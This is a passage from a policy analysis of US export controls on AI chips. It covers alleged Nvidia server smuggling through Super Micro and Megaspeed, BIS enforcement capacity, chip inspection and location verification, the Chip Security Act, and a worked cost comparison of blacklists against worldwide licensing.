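In a much larger case that is still before the courts, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker, in March 2026 over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion worth of its Nvidia servers to China. The men are Wally Liaw, who co-founded the company; Steven Chang; and Willy Sun, a contractor. At the roughly $43,000 per chip that Indosat paid for its Blackwell racks, $2.5 billion would buy about 58,000 chips, although prices vary a lot by model.

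Prosecutors allege that the men ordered through a pass-through company to hide the Chinese customers. After the real servers had gone to China, the men allegedly set up non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to get past inspectors. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant is accused of posing as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

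On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case and connected it to Megaspeed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges diversion on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, among others. Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly paid for servers, helped arrange their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. One of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

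Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) describes how the defendants allegedly got around the server maker's own compliance hold on Megaspeed, imposed in late February 2025. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and said in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be more than 8,000 chips.

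The Diffusion Rule exempted Japanese buyers, so even a worldwide licence requirement can miss a front company in an allied country, especially if a senior person at the seller is helping it.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The other allegations remain unproven. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives. Super Micro has said the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it is cooperating with investigators. Sun's plea is good evidence that a smuggling conspiracy existed, but it doesn't establish what Megaspeed knew.

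### What is known about Megaspeed

Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed itself. The company denies wrongdoing (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The December indictment appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked the company to smuggling allegations (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026).

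The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed after its own monitoring raised concerns, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). BIS listed Megaspeed about 17 months after Nvidia acted and 21 months after the server maker did. Investigators sometimes have reason to delay a public listing, because it warns the suspect. But BIS could have sent is-informed letters to a few large sellers much earlier.

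Nvidia's own checks have not settled whether Megaspeed diverted its chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told lawmakers in December that the company had not found evidence of diversion, and promised to find out whether it had happened. Senators also questioned him about his personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The charges don't accuse him or Nvidia of taking part in the scheme, and the Justice Department says it has no evidence that he broke the law. Still, Nvidia's findings can't replace an independent inspection, because a seller has a commercial interest in its customers and its chief executive had a personal connection to this one.

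Megaspeed has announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. A reliable count could show whether chips had left its data centres, but not who had used the ones that remained. Reporters traced nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia technology to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, but that figure is not an estimate of smuggling, since Alibaba could use chips in Johor without anyone moving them.

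The same Tom's Hardware report mentions charges against a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers. At eight chips per server, that would be about 7,300 chips.

### How many chips reach China illegally?

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggled chips cannot be counted directly, so the researchers relied on reported cases and other indirect evidence.

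The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips reached China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. The report relied on sales contracts, company filings and people familiar with the trade. At Indosat's price, $1 billion buys about 23,000 chips, or just over 90,000 a year if sales continued at that rate. That is below the CNAS median but within its range. The true count could be higher, because the $1 billion is a minimum, or lower, if smugglers' customers paid more per chip than Indosat did.

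If prosecutors are right, the Super Micro scheme alone involved tens of thousands of chips, so the bottom of the CNAS range looks too low unless most of that trade took place after 2024. We can learn little from court cases about the top of the range, because nobody knows what share of smugglers get caught.

Even 140,000 smuggled chips a year is far fewer than the 879,000 chips that BIS approved for China in six months. But smugglers can supply Blackwell chips, which BIS does not license for China, so smuggled chips may matter more than one would expect from their number. The November 2026 limits on renting could also increase demand for smuggled chips.

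### What BIS has to work with

For fiscal year 2027, the Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS, up from $191 million in 2025. The request is less than the value of two months of Aivres's exports to Southeast Asia. Avellar and Grunewald think even this increase would not fully close the agency's resource gap, and they also blame outdated technology.

BIS has had only about a dozen export control officers abroad in recent years. In 2025, a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. The agency has carried out somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks a year, covering every kind of controlled good, from machine tools to aircraft parts. One officer would have to make more than one visit a week to check each of Malaysia's 55 operating data centres once a year, without visiting any in Singapore or Thailand.

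BIS handled 37,943 license applications in fiscal 2023, taking an average of 38 days on each, and denied about 2 percent. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were stuck, and an official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. Such delays do more damage under default-deny licensing, because more sales have to wait for an answer.

How much a worldwide licence requirement would add depends mainly on its exemptions:

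extra applications a year = buyers who need licences × applications per buyer

The number of buyers is uncertain, so the table uses three invented cases and compares them with the 2023 workload.

| Design | Buyers | Applications each | Extra applications | Increase on 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempts allies, small orders and approved buyers | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Exempts allies only | 3,000 | 4 | 12,000 | 32% |
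| Exempts nobody | 10,000 | 6 | 60,000 | 158% |

If each application took 10 hours of staff time, the middle case would need about 67 full-time employees, which an agency with a $450 million budget could afford. The last case would need more than 300, and the government could not quickly train that many people to trace foreign ownership. Other departments that review applications would also need more staff.

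Examining applications is only part of the work. In the middle case, visiting one in ten buyers each year would add 300 checks abroad, a large increase on the existing total of somewhat more than a thousand. Without those visits, BIS would be approving buyers based largely on their documents, as it may have done with New Matrix, whose office was empty.

### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors at a data centre compare serial numbers on the hardware with those in export records. The alleged replica servers show why inspectors also need to check that the machines work. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking the identity of the company's representatives and looking for signs of tampering with labels. Attestation is a stronger test because a fake label can't defeat it. The chip is switched on and proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key built into it.

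Video inspections save travel but are easier to fake than visits in person, now that AI can generate convincing footage in real time. Inspectors can make faking harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack.

Under another proposal, the random return request, BIS would pick chips by serial number and give their owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate, where staff would check them and send them back. Operators at one American computing centre replaced about 0.45 percent of 1,056 Nvidia chips a year because of faults, so removing an occasional chip is routine work.

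For any kind of random sample, the chance of discovering a problem is roughly:

chance of picking at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of chips checked)

Suppose an operator bought 10,000 chips and secretly sent 1,000 of them to China. If BIS asks to inspect 30 chips at random, it has a 96 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing. If the operator sent only 100, the chance falls to 26 percent, and BIS would have to check about 300 chips to reach 95 percent. Sampling is therefore good at catching a company that diverts much of its stock, but it may miss one that diverts only a small share.

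A smuggler could bring a requested chip back before the deadline, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald propose requiring an established courier to reduce this risk, but the smuggler could carry the chip to Malaysia and hand it to the courier there. Repeatedly returning dozens of chips at short notice would be expensive, however.

All these checks start from a list of places where chips should be. Before 1991, international nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Chip inspectors would have the same difficulty finding an undeclared data centre.

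### Timing a signal

Delay-based location verification uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a question. The chip signs its answer with its secret key, so another device can't answer for it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the message has to go there and back, the limit is:

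maximum distance in kilometres = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that responds to a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than 750 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in mainland China, whose nearest point is more than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds to respond.

A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be in Shenzhen or on a congested network in Johor. An owner can also slow the answer by sending it along a roundabout route. Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone could use private high-speed connections to shorten the delay and make a chip seem closer than it is. This might work against a system that judges distance by ordinary internet speeds, but no connection can carry a signal faster than light. The system would also fail if somebody took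 control of a landmark or extracted a chip's key.

The method works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it can't track chips in a warehouse, and smugglers can evade it by keeping chips offline. A missing response would still be useful if BIS knew which chips should respond, because it could then ask the last known owner where the chip was.

Developers have tested a basic version on the H100. Nvidia is building its own for Blackwell chips, but as optional software that smugglers are unlikely to install. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and that a network of landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is less than the price of five of Indosat's racks.

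Location checks would not reveal remote use. If a developer in Beijing rents a chip in Johor, the chip answers from Johor.

### Registries and checks on customers

A registry would record each chip's serial number and owner, and ideally every resale. BIS already receives shipment data from exporters, but those records show what a company has bought over time, not what it still has. With a registry, officials could notice that two companies claimed the same chip, or that a firm had bought more chips than its building could hold. After listing Megaspeed, BIS could have looked up every chip the group was supposed to own.

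A chip registry's weakness is resale abroad, since the registry would depend on foreign resellers reporting honestly and on their governments helping when they didn't. It would work best with location checks, which can test whether a chip's recorded address is plausible.

Software can search company records for a buyer's links to a listed firm, but it won't find secret shareholders. Auditors can check how much computing power a cloud company has sold to each customer, which would help enforce the 12 million TPP limit on rentals to Chinese companies.

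It is harder to tell what a customer is doing with the chips. Ansari reports that software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Those tests did not involve customers trying to hide their work. They also distinguished AI training from other computing, but an operator relying on BIS's exemption for recommender systems has to distinguish one kind of AI from another. Chips that measure and limit their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, according to an estimate Ansari cites.

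Most of these tools can support either design, but not equally.

| Tool | Helps more with | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and return requests | Approved lists | A licence can name the site and require cooperation |
| Location checks | Approved lists, slightly | They can test a licensed address, but can also find unlicensed chips in China |
| Ownership registry | Both | It shows whether licensed buyers kept their chips and where a newly listed firm's chips are |
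| Searches of company records | Blacklists | They look for hidden links to named firms before a sale |
| Audits of rented computing power | Approved lists | The auditor can compare actual customers with those in the licence |

Inspections are more useful with an approved list than with a blacklist because BIS can make access to records a condition of the sale. A company that isn't on a blacklist and bought its chips without a licence has not agreed to that access. This advantage depends on BIS having enough staff to use the records. Without inspections, an approved list may be worse than a blacklist in one respect, because a seller can cite the government's approval as a reason to stop asking questions.

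### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require such checks. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that the department could choose among several mechanisms, including location signals and periodic inspections. Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an operator might know when to expect them. She also considers the deadlines too long. The department can fix the first problem more easily, since nothing in the wording she quotes prevents it from ordering surprise inspections.

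In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own work on Blackwell support Foster's account, at least for a basic system, but they don't show how well it would resist a determined smuggler.

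The bill is now part of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and The Business Times reported the next day that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days. The package also includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, which aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Neither measure was law on 9 December.

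The Chip Security Act would make the most difference to sales that need no licence. BIS has no routine way to learn whether a French start-up's H100s stay in France. If the department chose location signals, it could check those chips without making the start-up apply for a licence. If it instead accepted written statements from companies, an option Newsroom America lists, it would again rely on what buyers say about themselves.

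## Comparing the errors and costs of the two designs

Suppose that 1,000 companies outside the United States want AI chips, and that 20 of them would pass the chips to a foreign military. These numbers are invented. With a blacklist, officials block 8 of the 20 and miss 12. With a licence system, they miss only 2, but they also refuse 49 of the 980 harmless buyers and have to review all 1,000 applications.

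Licensing stops 10 more diversions than the blacklist, at the price of 49 wrongful refusals and 1,000 reviews. Let D be the harm avoided by preventing one diversion, R the harm done by refusing one harmless buyer, and V the cost of one review, including the time the buyer spends waiting. Default-deny then does better only if:

10 × D > 49 × R + 1,000 × V

Dividing by 10 gives:

D > 4.9 × R + 100 × V

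Licensing is therefore the better design only if preventing one diversion is worth more than the combined cost of 4.9 wrongful refusals and 100 reviews. If a wrongful refusal costs $500,000 and a review costs $5,000 (also invented), the threshold is $2.95 million, or about the price of one of Indosat's 72-chip racks. On these figures, licensing is better if a hostile army could do more than $2.95 million of harm with the chips from one diversion.

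Most of the refusals would still be mistakes, since 49 of the 67 buyers officials turn away, or 73 percent, are harmless. This happens even though officials judge 95 percent of harmless buyers correctly, because harmless buyers outnumber forbidden ones 49 to 1.

The example understates the blacklist's errors and costs by assuming that officials never list the wrong firm and that sellers can check names at no cost. It also overstates the benefit of licensing by assuming that refused buyers go without chips. If half of them got equivalent chips from a smuggler or a Chinese supplier, refusing a forbidden buyer would prevent only half as much harm on average.

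### When the answer changes

The result depends heavily on a few of the invented numbers. The table changes them one or two at a time.

| Case | Extra diversions stopped | Wrongful refusals | Reviews | A prevented diversion must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 49 | 1,000 | 4.9 refusals + 100 reviews |
| Only 2 of the 1,000 buyers are forbidden | 1 | 49.9 | 1,000 | 49.9 refusals + 1,000 reviews |
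| 100 of the 1,000 are forbidden | 50 | 45 | 1,000 | 0.9 refusals + 20 reviews |
| New companies are easy to form, so the blacklist stops only 2 of the 20 | 16 | 49 | 1,000 | 3.1 refusals + 63 reviews |
| The new companies also fool licensing officials, who stop only 8 | 6 | 49 | 1,000 | 8.2 refusals + 167 reviews |
| Only the 100 largest orders need a licence, and 10 of them are from forbidden buyers | 5 | 4.5 | 100 | 0.9 refusals + 20 reviews |

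The share of buyers who are forbidden matters most. When it falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the case for licensing becomes about ten times harder to make. A government could reasonably require licences in one country and not in another, as BIS did in November 2026 when it singled out Malaysia and four other countries. But justifying that choice requires some idea of the share in each country. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for its choice.

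The fourth row supports the usual argument that shell companies weaken the case for blacklists, but the fifth row shows that they can also weaken the case for licensing. If a new company's papers satisfy officials, the government pays for 1,000 reviews and still lets most of the forbidden buyers through. BIS cleared New Matrix, the 17-month-old company whose office was a bare shell, under a licence system.

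The harm from a diversion and the harm from a wrongful refusal both tend to grow with the number of chips in an order, while the cost of a review stays roughly the same. At $5,000 a review, the 100 reviews needed to prevent one more diversion cost $500,000, which is $62,500 per chip if every order is for an eight-chip server and about $63 per chip if every order is for 8,000 chips. Exempting small orders therefore saves a lot of effort, as long as buyers cannot split a large order among several shell companies.

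Ignoring small orders is safe if the concern is frontier training, but not if a few chips are enough to cause most of the harm. A military laboratory that wants 16 H100s to run a downloaded model, for example, may gain nearly as much from them as it would from 1,000.

### What chip makers have lost

Some lost sales are easy to connect to a rule. The US government began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, and the next month Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. Nvidia had designed the chip for China, so it had few other buyers.

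The losses of 2026 are harder to assign. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter it reported on 17 November. Nvidia put its total data-centre revenue for the quarter at $107.6 billion, 110 percent more than a year earlier, so these shipments made up about 2 percent of the total.

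Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and its interim chief executive since Jensen Huang's resignation, said the company would ship no more licensed Hopper products to China. Washington had approved the sales (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026), so the lost sales did not result from a refused licence, although political pressure over smuggling may have played a part. Beijing's import limits had already held sales down.

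The quarter's figure is also hard to reconcile with the report of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. If Nvidia received $2.4 billion for all of them, each cost $4,000, but modern AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales under another country, or the count may be too high.

Licence applications are no better as a measure of lost sales. Companies applied to send China roughly 2.5 million chips that BIS did not approve. At an assumed $30,000 each, those chips would have been worth about $76 billion, but nobody knows how many of them Chinese customers would have bought or Beijing would have let in.

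The seller's loss also depends on whether it has other customers. When a chip maker can sell everything it makes, a refused chip goes to another buyer and the maker loses little, though the refused company may lose its whole project. Nvidia's rapid growth since the controls began suggests that the makers' share of R has been small for chips with buyers elsewhere and larger for chips like the H20.

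### What compliance costs

BIS's budget gives a rough idea of what a license review costs the public. Dividing the agency's whole 2025 budget by the number of applications it handled in fiscal 2023 gives about $5,000 per application. BIS's own cost per application is lower because it also spends money on enforcement, but other departments review applications too, which adds to the public cost.

Companies' costs are less visible. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres, foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including checking whether they are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from China or other restricted places. Morrison Foerster advises companies to reassess their contracts and supply chains as well as their customer checks. Nvidia has set up a standing board committee on national security and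 export controls, which one Beijing analyst told Tao and Chi might lead the company to restrict itself more than the law requires. If so, some harmless buyers will be unable to buy chips even though no official blocked the sale.

Blacklists can impose these costs too, as default-deny licensing does. The Affiliates Rule, which extended a blacklist, required a distributor of cheap sensors to trace its customers' owners. Under either design, tracing owners is expensive compared with checking a name against a list.

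Licence counts and budgets leave out the cost of delay, which can be nearly as high as the cost of wrongful refusals. In the original example, 931 harmless buyers get their licences after waiting. If each loses $20,000 by waiting, the total is $18.6 million, compared with $24.5 million for the 49 wrongful refusals at $500,000 each.

### Partner countries

Foreign buyers and their governments bear much of the loss when a licence is wrongly refused. In Malaysia, for example, the new licence requirement applies to local companies but exempts their American competitors. An agency that answers to Congress may give too little weight to losses abroad.

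The clearest harm to allies came from the June 2026 model controls, which cut off their businesses and governments without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that states that depend on foreign models should treat such a loss of access as a risk to their cyber defence. Few of these states could afford to train a frontier model, so they recommend negotiating guarantees of access, sharing capacity within a region and keeping downloadable models in reserve. Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese, so a control meant to protect an American lead could send allies to Chinese developers.

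Most claims about the effects of the November chip rule are still forecasts, including the anonymous warning about unbuilt data centres in South-East Asia. Electricity prices or a weaker market for AI could also cause a slowdown in Johor next year.

Partners can also gain from American controls. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) describes how foreign makers of chipmaking equipment used unilateral American restrictions to win Chinese customers. Those firms had competing machines ready to sell. Few companies outside the United States and China could take over sales of the fastest AI chips in the same way.

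The United States can reduce the friction by exempting partners that adopt similar rules. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, the December 2024 equipment rules exempted 33 countries, including Japan and most of the European Union, but not South Korea or Taiwan. Officials hoped the exemption would encourage South Korea to adopt its own controls. CSIS thought South Korea might prefer to remain under the American rules, because China would then have less reason to retaliate against it.

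### Huawei's growth and the case against denial

Some critics argue that refusing to sell chips to China speeds up the growth of its chip industry. A Chinese developer that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to use an inferior domestic processor. If it can't, it buys from Huawei, which helps fund Huawei's next design, and adapts its software to run on Huawei's chips.

Huawei's position has improved. Its chairman Eric Xu said in September 2026 that its Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This was easy to achieve because Nvidia had sold very little there in the first half of the year, and Huawei acknowledged that figures for Nvidia's share were hard to collect. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that Huawei and Cambricon were expected to take a much larger share of the country's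 AI servers.

Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but Huawei admits that it cannot meet demand. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best, though the company is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. Huawei is unlikely to export many chips while its Chinese customers are waiting for theirs.

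It is much harder to say how much of this growth a particular American rule caused. Entity List restrictions cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, two years before the United States restricted AI chip exports to all of China. By September 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* cites this as the most dramatic sign that Washington had underestimated Chinese workarounds. Beijing also had its own policy of self-reliance throughout, and in 2026 it held back imports that Washington had approved. Demand for AI chips rose everywhere during this period as well.

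Blacklisting gave Huawei a strong incentive to replace American suppliers, which weakens the argument that blacklists are better because they encourage less substitution. But country-wide denial also gives Huawei customers. Alibaba and Tencent would have less reason to buy its Ascend chips if the United States blocked only military buyers.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that without controls China would import 100 units of computing power a year and make another 20 itself in the first year, with domestic output growing 30 percent a year. Controls cut imports to 20 units a year but raise domestic growth to 60 percent. China then gets 40 units instead of 120 in the first year, but about 230 instead of 174 in the sixth. By the eighth year, its cumulative total is also higher with controls than without them.

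With those numbers, someone who thinks the next five years of AI will be decisive should favour denial, and someone who expects a long contest should be wary of it. The crossover disappears if denial doesn't raise the growth rate, and controls on inputs could prevent that rise. In December 2024, BIS restricted sales to China of one such input, the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. CSIS notes that only three companies, in South Korea and the United States, dominated the world market for it. Huawei is now developing its own. The critics' case is therefore stronger against chip controls alone than against chip controls combined with effective limits on memory and chipmaking equipment.

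Estimates of China's share of the world's computing power are too rough to settle the comparison. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing CNAS, report that the United States and China together control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI put the American share at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at about 15 percent, based on a sample of large AI computing clusters. China may have disclosed fewer of its clusters since then, and chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia count as Malaysian.

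Even a precise figure for China's share would not show what the controls achieved, because American companies have spent enormous sums on data centres for their own reasons, and China's share could fall without any controls. Isolating the effect would require an estimate of how many chips Chinese companies would have bought if they had been free to, which Beijing's import limits now make harder to produce.

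### Fewer restrictions or wider licensing

Chip makers want to sell to as many countries as they can, and their best argument is that if developers worldwide write their programs for American chips, the United States keeps its influence and its suppliers keep their customers, even after rival hardware improves. In September 2026 Huawei said it had moved its Ascend software platform to community-driven open-source development. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, told Tao and Chi that Nvidia could face tougher competition in China even if Washington later eased its restrictions.

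The makers also say they need foreign sales to pay for research. That argument was stronger before Nvidia doubled its revenue in a year while selling little to China. The software argument still holds, but Washington can't keep Chinese developers on American chips if Beijing won't let them import the chips.

Many security analysts and members of Congress want tighter controls instead. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's best AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* makes the more practical argument that each approved H200 sale gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have had, and so helps it develop better frontier models. This argument treats China's total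 supply of computing power as the danger, so it applies even when no military buyer can be found.

If that is right, the opening example doesn't fit sales to China. All 1,000 buyers there add to the supply that the government wants to limit, so refusing harmless buyers is part of the policy's purpose. The example still fits sales to Malaysia or Brazil, where the government objects only to buyers who would pass the chips on or rent them to Chinese companies. Much of the disagreement between chip makers and security analysts comes from having different situations in mind.

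The case for requiring licenses worldwide is weaker than the case for requiring them for exports to China. Officials would see more large orders, but they could still miss a front company in an allied country. Paul Scharre of CNAS (2023) described the problem as cutting China off without "unduly constraining American businesses". A worldwide requirement with no exemptions would subject thousands of ordinary buyers to review to find a few forbidden ones.

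### A shorter list with better intelligence

A government could instead spend the money for those reviews on investigators and add names to the blacklist faster. In discussing the November rule, Bureaucracy Times similarly asks how much diversion BIS could stop by enforcing its existing controls better rather than requiring more licences.

The numbers can support this approach. If better intelligence let officials block 15 of the 20 forbidden buyers, licensing would stop only 3 more. Licensing would then be justified only if preventing one diversion were worth more than 16 wrongful refusals and 333 reviews. If each review costs $5,000 and each investigator costs $200,000 a year, the $5 million needed for 1,000 reviews could instead pay for perhaps 25 investigators for a year. To reach 15, they would have to find seven more forbidden buyers than officials find now.

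More staff might have shortened the long delays before BIS listed Megaspeed and Nettrix, but diplomacy also contributed to them. Investigators can't help much if their government won't publish their findings for fear of upsetting a truce.

Even correctly listed firms can still gain access to restricted technology. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlytek, after being listed, used Nvidia's A100 chips by renting access through third parties. SenseTime, another listed company, was accused of buying restricted components through intermediaries. Industry sources also told CSIS that Huawei, SMIC and the memory maker YMTC had used networks of shell companies and partners to get American equipment and parts, despite strict rules on users and uses.

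Better intelligence would also improve a licence system, because officials would wrongly approve or refuse fewer licences. It is therefore a reason to prefer a narrow list only if it improves the list more than it improves licensing. That seems most likely where forbidden buyers are rare and officials already know the main networks, as they might in a small allied country.

### The nuclear precedent

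Governments have run a default-deny system for nuclear technology for decades. Since 1954 American law has required a cooperation agreement with the buyer's government before a company can export a reactor or its fuel. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have generally agreed to supply reactors and fuel only to countries that put all their nuclear activities under international inspection, though the five recognised nuclear-weapon states are exempt.

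*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) names nuclear non-proliferation as one model for controlling the computing power used to train dangerous AI. It resembles an approved list of countries in that a buyer's government accepts inspections and gets access to technology in return, much as BIS offered larger chip allowances in 2025 to countries that gave security assurances. Politics can also override the entry conditions. In 2008 nuclear suppliers made an exception for India, which had nuclear weapons and had not opened all its facilities to inspectors.

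The analogy with nuclear reactor exports is weak on the burden of reviews. A country buys a handful of reactors, usually through a state body or a large utility, and officials can spend years examining each sale. Thousands of private companies buy AI chips, and a year's delay can make an order obsolete. Inspectors can also return to the same reactor for decades and account for its fuel by weight, whereas someone can move a server by lorry overnight. Data centre owners can also let foreign customers use their chips over the internet, which has no equivalent for reactors.

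Chip suppliers have fewer interests in common than nuclear suppliers do. The United States, Russia, France and China all belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and none of them wants more countries to have nuclear weapons. But China is the main target of American chip controls, and Huawei, a Chinese company, is the supplier most likely to benefit when the United States refuses a sale.
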